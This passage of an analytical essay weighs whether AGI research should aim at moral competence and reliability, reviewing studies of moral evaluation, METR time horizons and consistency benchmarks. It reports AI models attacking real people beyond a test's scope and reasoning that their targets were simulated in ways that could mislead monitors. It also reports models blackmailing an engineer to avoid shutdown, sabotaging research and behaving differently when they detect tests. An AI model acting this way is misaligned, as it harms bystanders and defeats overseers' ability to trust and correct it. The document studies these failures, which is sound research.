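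But the thesis is about which combinations are possible, and gives little indication of which are likely. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of moral argument, so the models may pick up human values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, considers most current models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, would reach after much more reflection and those a median human would reach, he would probably pick Claude's. He remains very worried about future systems.

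Researchers who plan for AGI often take something like orthogonality for granted. Shah and colleagues devote much of their safety plan to misalignment, which would be unnecessary if capability reliably brought good conduct. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, also treats a system's motives as a separate technical problem. He wants developers to control them well enough that the system won't go rogue even where it could succeed. These researchers therefore already agree with critics who point out that intelligence does not guarantee goodness. The disagreement is over whether moral competence should be part of the goal of AGI research or whether developers can add it through alignment work.

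There is a good reason to leave moral competence out of the definition of AGI. If the definition required good conduct, a system that could do nearly all human work but was willing to deceive its owners would not count as AGI, even though safety planners need to prepare for exactly that system. This reason does not apply to a research goal, because nobody sensible wants to build such a system. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would add that leaving values out of a goal is itself a choice about values. The criticism is therefore stronger against AGI as a research goal than against its use in safety planning.

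### Google DeepMind's proposal

Making moral competence part of the goal of AGI research would require a way to measure it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral competence from moral performance. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The distinction builds on one the linguist Noam Chomsky drew between what speakers know of their language and how they use it on a given occasion. Competence matters in practice because a model that gives good answers for the right reasons is more likely to keep giving them in untested cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the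 paper's co-authors works, gives the example of relying on a model to decide how to allocate organ transplants.

Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to measuring it:

- **The facsimile problem.** A model can imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitment underneath. Its training data contain a great deal of such reasoning to imitate.
- **Moral multidimensionality.** Moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral at all, and which ones matter changes with the context. A model can reach the right verdict by attending to the wrong detail.
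- **Moral pluralism.** Developers deploy the same model across societies with different moral traditions, and the model can produce answers from several incompatible points of view. Few human advisers have had to meet a standard suited to that.

They recommend combining adversarial tests, to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, to find positive evidence that the model is responding to the right considerations. Suppose a model condemns a doctor for reading a patient's letters. An adversarial test might keep the wording almost the same but make the patient blind and have her ask the doctor to read the letters aloud. A model that still condemned the doctor would be reacting to a familiar pattern. A confirmatory test might vary the patient's consent and the doctor's name separately, to check that the verdict depends on the consent and not on the name.

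This is a modest idea of competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current language models lack competence if the term also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But researchers can test for the modest kind without first settling whether a model can care about anybody.

### How well models judge

Models have done well for some time at identifying what people judge right. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and there is little reason to expect newer models to do worse. But the study measured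 how the advice struck its readers, and a good imitation of moral competence would strike them just as well.

Researchers at the Australian National University and elsewhere have complained that most tests share this weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that test cases usually highlight the morally important features, and that testers rarely check whether a model notices when it needs more information. In their own tests, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues scored models on identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising gaps. Models generally beat non-experts on existing ethical vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people on new cases that mixed the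 relevant features with irrelevant ones. Those were 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at finding the relevant features.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine newer models for consistency, without deciding which verdicts were right. In one scenario, an agent that monitors an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will make the spill worse. The researchers told the story in five wordings and at five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. In the other scenarios, an agent could sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, or tell a prospective customer of a financial company about its data policies.

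Libert and colleagues looked for four properties in an agent's choices. The choices shouldn't depend on the wording. They may change as the harm grows, but they shouldn't switch back and forth. They should be nearly the same in every run, rather than split about evenly between acting and not acting. And in extra versions where everyone affected wanted the same thing and the people in charge allowed it, the agent should do it. No model had all four properties across the three scenarios. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and success in one scenario did not predict success in another.

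The 99 points are the worst case, and the design forces a quick choice between two defensible options, where small influences are likely to matter most. People's moral verdicts also shift with wording, and the study of nine models had no human comparison group. Libert and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that such agents are not yet the kind of thing to which alignment can meaningfully apply. Still, nobody would call an engineer competent if the decision to stop a chemical leak depended on how a memo was worded.

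### Judgement without conduct

The clearest evidence that a model can know better and still act badly comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. During the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took hostile actions against real people unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its public models switched off.

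In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied similar situations in simulation. When they asked Mythos 5 separately, it often said that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it went ahead when carrying out the task in the same circumstances. More evidence that the person was real improved its answers but not its conduct. An explicit written instruction not to attack helped a great deal, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often did what they said would be harmful.

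Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also tended to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about this, all favouring the conclusion that the target was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning", a habit also familiar in people. Anthropic found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", in varying degrees, in its own cybersecurity incidents. Such arguments also make supervision harder, because they may mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

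Some of these results depend on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the person was real, the models' answers and conduct clearly differed in just three cases. A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven and did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised simulations too often.

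Even so, the gap is hard to explain as a lack of intelligence or moral knowledge, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked. It lacked a disposition to raise the question itself and act on the answer. That supports the critics' claim that capability does not bring moral competence. It doesn't yet show that the target was wrong, because safety researchers would call the same behaviour a failure of alignment, the problem they say they are working on. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they could not check this without details of the training.

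### How far ethical training carries over

Developers can add moral competence to an already capable model only if what it learns in training carries over to situations it wasn't trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but the dilemmas required a model to act on its own with tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue machines. It behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

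They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar temptation and did not give in. The average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 percent when they used nearly three times as much of this material.

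A different set of examples worked as well with 1/28 of the text. In these, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the model never had to resist a temptation of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

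Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Few if any of the stories resembled the tests, but training on a large enough collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

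This is evidence that developers can add moral competence. Reasons worked better than examples, as one would hope if the model were learning more than a list of forbidden acts, but this is not evidence that the model acts *for* those reasons. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which resembles the facsimile problem. The experiments also used older, smaller models and a limited set of tests. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, whose conduct at UK AISI came two months after the paper.

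Other results are also hopeful, with similar limits. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on different documents about the values each should have, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods that reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, and the improvements carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this on one small open model but got much weaker results on others, perhaps because its training data were not good enough or because newer models had less room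 to improve.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement rests on experience rather than a single experiment, but the people who made it had worked on the company's incident investigations and had little to gain by saying it. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, because a technique can carry over surprisingly far from one set of tests to another and still fail to carry over to a long task of a kind nobody foresaw.

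Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. This makes it harder to test whether a model acts for the right reasons, because its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to its actual reasons. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

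### Objections to a moral target

People disagree about morality, so a field that made moral competence part of its goal would have to decide whose morality to use. *Language Model Moral Competence*, from MINT, the Australian research group to which Kilov and Lazar belong, observes that existing benchmarks define moral competence differently and lead to different conclusions about the same abilities.

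Libert and colleagues partly answer this question by treating coherence as a minimum requirement for any moral outlook. A Catholic hospital and a secular one may want different advice about the end of life, but neither wants advice that changes with the punctuation of the question. Coherence is not enough for moral competence, since Bostrom's paperclip maximiser might choose with perfect consistency. But many ordinary duties also need no deep theory. Neither hospital would want an agent that attacked strangers to finish a task, and when Mythos 5 was asked about such behaviour, it usually answered that this was unacceptable.

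A moral score would also be easy to game, and *Teaching Claude Why* contains an example. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A company that had to pass a moral test before calling its model AGI would have a strong incentive to train on the test. Secret and frequently changed tests would help, though less with models that can tell when they are being tested. Developers can game capability tests too, but a model trained to pass a particular mathematics exam fails visibly on new problems, while a model that has learned to look moral may not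 misbehave until it can do serious harm.

The most basic objection is that machines should not make moral judgements for people at all. Someone has to answer for a decision about a transplant, and a model cannot be sued, shamed or stripped of a licence. If hundreds of millions of people took moral advice from a few models, the companies behind them would gain great influence over what people think is right. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on a moral dilemma and swayed people's judgement anyway. Certifying a model as morally competent could make people defer to it more.

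This is a strong argument against giving a model moral authority, but a weaker one against wanting it to be morally competent. An agent that does a company's purchasing will have chances to deceive suppliers even if nobody has given it moral authority. Moral competence also includes knowing when to leave a decision to someone else. Kilov and colleagues give credit for recognising missing information, and under Libert and colleagues' conditions an agent that consistently waits for a person counts as decisive. Someone who thinks a model should not even decide when to defer has a reason to prefer systems that do not act by themselves.

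### What would count against each side

People who would leave moral competence to alignment work are betting that this work can keep up with capability. That would look less likely if new models kept getting better at long tasks while the gap between what they call harmful and what they do stayed the same or grew, despite better training. Stronger evidence would come from comparing two models of similar ability, one trained with moral aims from the start and the other given them at the end. If the first behaved much better in unfamiliar work, adding ethics afterwards would look like a mistake. Li and colleagues' method already falls between these two approaches, because it gives a model its values after general training but before the usual alignment stage.

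People who want moral competence included in the goal of AI research would have to reconsider if training at the end of development proved enough to produce it. To show this, outside evaluators would have to find that models from several companies acted in line with their stated judgements on long tasks unlike anything in their training, without detecting that they were being tested. Opus 5.5's clean record is a start, but it may have recognised the test, and the evidence would have to rule that out. The case for the roadmap's approach would also be much weaker if scores for moral competence predicted conduct no better than simple verdicts do.

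It would count against both if models became better behaved as they became more capable, with no change in their alignment training. Capability would then bring moral competence in practice, even though Bostrom's thesis allows for exceptions. Newer Claude models seem to behave better, but Anthropic has also been changing their alignment training, so their record can't separate the effects of capability from those of training.

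## Whether general capability brings reliability on particular tasks

A well-behaved model can still make mistakes. A hospital that uses a model to copy drug doses from one record to another needs the right dose every time, however good the model is at mathematics or law. Reliability means doing a given task correctly again and again, even when conditions change slightly, with failures that people can foresee and limit. Some critics think developers who pursue AGI neglect reliability, while many defenders expect it to improve as models become more capable.

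Most benchmarks report average scores, which can't show whether a generally capable model is reliable on a particular task. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of a hospital's doses right. The first always gets children's doses wrong and makes no other errors. The second gets a different tenth of the doses wrong each day. The hospital could use the first model if a pharmacist handled children's doses, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

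### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers have two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If a model succeeds on 90 percent of tries, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (pass@k) is almost exactly 100 percent, but its chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^k) is 43 percent. A model that succeeds on 99 percent of tries has a 92 percent chance of completing eight without a mistake, but only a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred.

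Which measure matters depends on whether a good answer is easy to recognise. A laboratory looking for a proof needs only one success, because it can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence of what models can do at least once, but weak evidence of what they do every time. A bank that lets an agent make payments bears the consequences of every attempt, including the failures.

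### Time horizons at higher success rates

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and uses an average of their times on successful attempts as each task's length. It then runs a model several times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

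For the best public models, with their 27-hour horizon, a job that takes three or four working days is a coin toss. Few employers would accept that, so it helps to ask what 27 hours implies at higher success rates. The simplest assumption is that a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its success rate then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work. For a 50 percent horizon $h$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and the longest task it completes with probability $p$, are

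$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h} \qquad\qquad t_p = h \log_2 (1/p)$$

If $h$ is 27 hours, the horizon is about 8.7 hours at 80 percent success and about 23 minutes at 99 percent. Depending on the success rate required, the same model could fairly be said to manage several days of work or less than half an hour.

Real models don't have a constant failure rate, and METR's 80 percent horizons are shorter than this calculation would suggest. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which would imply 44 minutes at 80 percent. METR's figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. A constant failure rate would imply nearly four hours at 80 percent, but METR's curve gave little more than one hour.

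METR's curve is

$$t_p = h \left( \frac{1}{p} - 1 \right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a slope that METR fits separately for each model. A shallow slope means that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, but also that it rises slowly as they get shorter. In a review of these methods, METR (2026) found that the 80 percent figures may be too low. Models sometimes fail very short tasks that ought to be easy, and those few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record had only improved.

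The choice of curve matters even more at 99 percent. GPT-5's figures imply a 99 percent horizon of about two minutes under a constant failure rate and about half a minute under METR's formula. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Giving a model shorter tasks may also help less than either formula implies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. If a manager cuts a half-hour job into two-minute pieces, the model may therefore fail at each piece almost as often as it failed at the whole job.

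A model with a 50 percent success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If users could tell beforehand which tasks it would always complete, they could rely on it for some two-hour jobs. So reliability depends partly on whether people can predict a model's failures, which a time horizon does not measure.

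### Errors on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions that most people can answer in about a minute. They wrote tasks such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a task only if at least one of a group of models had failed it and at least three of four people had solved its original version. The final benchmark has 136 tasks, each in four versions with changes such as new names or a different layout, for a total of 544 questions.

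Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times and calculated a consistency score, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six would all be correct. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has a single-try score of 83 percent but a consistency score of 33 percent, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the error. To pass a whole family, a model must answer all four versions correctly on all four attempts.

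| Model | One try | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be consistent. When one success in 16 tries was enough to pass, all five passed every family of questions.

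Even so, the models were more consistent than their averages would suggest. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70 percent of the families instead of 92 percent. Across all the models, roughly half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. This would help users if they could guess which questions those were, but failure on one version of a task only weakly predicted failure on the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced only 11 failures, so testing the models on those three would have given little warning about the fourth.

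Individual human raters answered 90.8 percent of the original versions correctly, fewer than the best models did. But the raters had the most trouble with logic and arithmetic, where models were strongest, and the least with pictures. Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects, made up 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. In another 8 percent, the model answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. A supervisor can easily miss such errors, because a person who made them would usually be bad at the whole subject.

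The scores show that a model can be capable of a simple task but not reliable at it. They don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody asked the human raters to answer each question four times in four versions.

The same unevenness appears between whole fields. In OpenAI's reported scores, which AGI Society collected, GPT-6 Astra got 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of work. It got 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3 percent on another test of agents.

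The gap between the first two scores is hard to interpret. Whoever designs a benchmark decides how hard it is, so 41 percent on one may be a greater achievement than 97 percent on another, and neither score comes from repeated trials. Still, a person who could solve nearly all of the mathematics would probably learn routine office work quickly, and an employer would have had no good evidence for assuming the same of Astra.

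### Measuring reliability as engineers do

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear reactors long ago stopped treating reliability as a single number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies their approach to AI agents. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the paper, also wrote *AGI is not a milestone*.

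| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost on each run | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Coping with rewording, faulty tools and changed data formats | Paraphrased requests, injected faults, renamed or reordered fields |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the chance of success | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
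| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | A language model reviewed the record of each run |

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

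Over those two years accuracy rose greatly, while overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because more capable models have more ways to attempt a task.

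Part of this result comes from how the researchers define consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, $\hat{p}$, and calculate $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five. A better model that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36, although any user would prefer it to one that always fails. The researchers intended this, since they wanted to measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, independently of its accuracy. A user who wants to know how often an agent will succeed five times in a row needs pass^k, and a more accurate model will usually score higher on that measure.

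Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic work, and that developers keep moving on to harder tasks. Until then, two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how safely people can use them. This seems right, though the study used two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, which is a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. It also predates the models of autumn 2026.

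### Systems without normal operating conditions

All of these tests require someone to choose the tasks, which is why Gebru and Torres doubt that anyone can properly test a system meant for every environment. Engineers normally specify a system's purpose and operating conditions, then test it under those conditions, but a system meant to do anything anywhere has no such conditions to specify.

Statistics partly supports this argument. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only if the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Engineers know fairly well how a lift or a blood test will be used, but nobody can draw a random sample of the tasks people might give a general assistant next year.

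*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) applies a similar argument to British policing. To build a narrow system, such as one that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, developers must define the task and collect examples with known answers. This also lets them measure the system's error rate and break it down by ethnicity or age. Police forces have had serious trouble with narrow AI, including biased systems, but researchers could measure the bias. Because each kind of system does one task, findings about it from one force are useful to others.

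A general-purpose model lets a police force skip all this. An officer can ask the same model to draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort reports about children at risk, and each new use takes only as long to set up as writing a request. Relins and Birks argue that there is often no agreed standard for judging the result. A summary may leave out the detail that would have cleared the suspect, even if every sentence in it is true. They want police forces to use the simplest technology that will do a job, and to stop using general-purpose models in operations until there is adequate evidence about them.

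Their strongest point is about incentives. The developer of a narrow system has to measure its errors in order to build it, but the buyer of a general system can skip that measurement. This is a version of the generality debt that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. The claim that nobody *can* measure accuracy is weaker. A police force could collect a few thousand witness statements, have detectives mark the facts that matter in each, and count how many the model omits. Detectives would disagree about some of those facts, but they would also disagree about a colleague's summary. The difficulty comes from the task, so it would also apply to a narrow system for summarising statements.

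Waymo's driverless taxis show how a system's safety can be tested when its task is fixed. They do one job, in areas and conditions that the company chooses, and their failures are easy to count. Waymo's published research compares its crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers, and AGI Society lists this research among the established ways to test autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a future self-driving car as an example of a system with high autonomy and high intelligence but little generality. Even if such a car drove better than any person, the risk of people losing control of it would be negligible.

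Roads are unpredictable, and no tester could list everything a car might encounter. Waymo can still measure reliability because it limits where its cars go, counts their crashes, and can compare them with data on human driving. None of this requires narrow software, so a hospital could restrict a general-purpose model to one kind of medical record and keep similar statistics. But those statistics would not show that the model was reliable on another task, just as a good crash record in Phoenix would not show that the cars could handle snow.

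The untestability argument is therefore most persuasive against a developer who releases an agent for use on any task and calls it reliable. A developer could answer it by making a separate reliability claim for each task, but a product sold that way would lose much of the appeal of AGI.

### A proof about accuracy and trust

Some computer scientists have looked for limits that no amount of testing or training could remove. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can have all three properties in their title. The meaning of this result depends on three strict definitions, though an earlier version sounded more alarming because it used the terms "safe" and "AGI". A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assumes it is accurate. It has human-level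 reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It considers an AI system, A, and a program, G, that queries A about whether G always stops. If A answers yes, G runs for ever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

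An accurate A cannot answer yes, because G would then run for ever, making the answer false. So A must give some other output, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always stops. They have solved a problem that A cannot, so A falls short of human-level reasoning. This version assumes that A always produces some output. In the full proof, Panigrahy and Sharan drop that assumption by having the program inspect a record of A's computation. They also extend the result to planning problems and to systems that give probabilities instead of firm answers. Retraining A to handle G does not help, because the new system has its own G.

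The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on whether a model can be trusted with payments or drug doses. A system fails the test for human-level reasoning if it misses a single problem, constructed from the system itself. The main definitions of AGI require good performance on most tasks or a match with a typical educated adult, so a system could meet any of them and still answer "don't know" to that problem. A second AI system that trusted the first could solve the problem as easily as a person could, so the result does not separate people from machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result concerns the worst case and that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

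The theorem also uses a stronger notion of trust than the everyday one. A user who thinks A is right 99.99 percent of the time has good reason to believe that G will stop, but no proof. When accuracy and generality conflict in this example, the accurate system gives up a little generality by answering "I don't know", which most people who worry about reliability would welcome.

### Whether reliability is catching up

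Defenders of general methods can point to the 3.6-month doubling time that METR's researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR has found very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success rates and expects the same at higher ones. If that is right, nobody needs a separate programme for reliability, because tasks that are hard for models now will become easy for them as they improve.

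Under the constant-failure model, an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do 23-minute tasks with 99 percent success. Its horizon would have to double a little more than four times for it to do eight-hour tasks at that rate, which would take about 16 months at the current pace. Raising the required success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the tasks it can do ten times shorter, so each extra nine adds about a year. That is a short wait for most businesses, though not for someone who needs aircraft-grade software.

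Humanity's First Exam offers some support for the view that general capability brings reliability on particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed about 83 percent of the families, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, passed about 92 percent. Anthropic's Fable improved from 50 percent in version 5.1 to 74 percent in version 5.2. More reasoning also helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35 percent of families at low effort and 68 percent at its highest setting. However, the gains were much smaller on pictures than on text and symbols, and more capable models did not always rank higher, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon did better than the more powerful Carbon.

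There are reasons to doubt that the trend will lead to full reliability. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, METR's 50 percent horizon grew about fivefold and its 80 percent horizon less than threefold. METR's experiment with short tasks suggests that some of that difference may be an artefact of the curve. The trend itself looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

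A larger doubt is whether these results extend to other kinds of work. METR's established tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do markedly worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR has since added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the time horizon extrapolated from benchmarks at 80 percent success is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

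The failures on very easy tasks may matter most. If a model has a 1 percent chance of failing any task, however short, then it can't succeed more than 99 percent of the time at any task length, even if its 50 percent horizon grows. METR cites research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, which is why pilots use checklists and banks require two signatures. Developers could add similar checks to a model, but these work only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake as the model. On Humanity's First Exam, models from different companies tended to fail the same version of a question, so checking with a second model may help less than expected.

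Several measurements would do much to settle the question. METR or another group could build enough short tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon directly and see whether it doubles as fast as the 50 percent one. Kelly and colleagues have kept 432 of their 544 questions private, so later models' scores on those should show whether the gap between one success and sixteen keeps closing when developers can't train on the questions. Researchers could also measure whether models are getting better at identifying which of their own answers are wrong, because a model that hands over the 5 percent of its work it would get wrong can be dependable long before it is perfect.

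The most informative test would be to give a new general model a job where a specialised system already has a long record, and count how often each fails over many thousands of cases. If general models matched specialised systems across many jobs without extra work on reliability, the critics would be wrong on this point. If each job still needed its own months of testing and repair, general capability would be a useful starting point, but most of the work of making the model reliable would remain.

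## Whether safety can be judged apart from social setting

A hospital could harm patients even with a model that copies drug doses correctly every time, because nurses might stop checking prescriptions and miss a doctor's mistake. For this reason, engineers who work on complex systems study how people and machines behave together, as well as whether each part works. Some critics of AGI think AI should be studied the same way. They argue that safety is a property of a system in use by particular people and institutions, and cannot be judged from the model alone. If so, knowing whether a model had reached AGI would not tell anyone whether it was safe.

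### What a model cannot see

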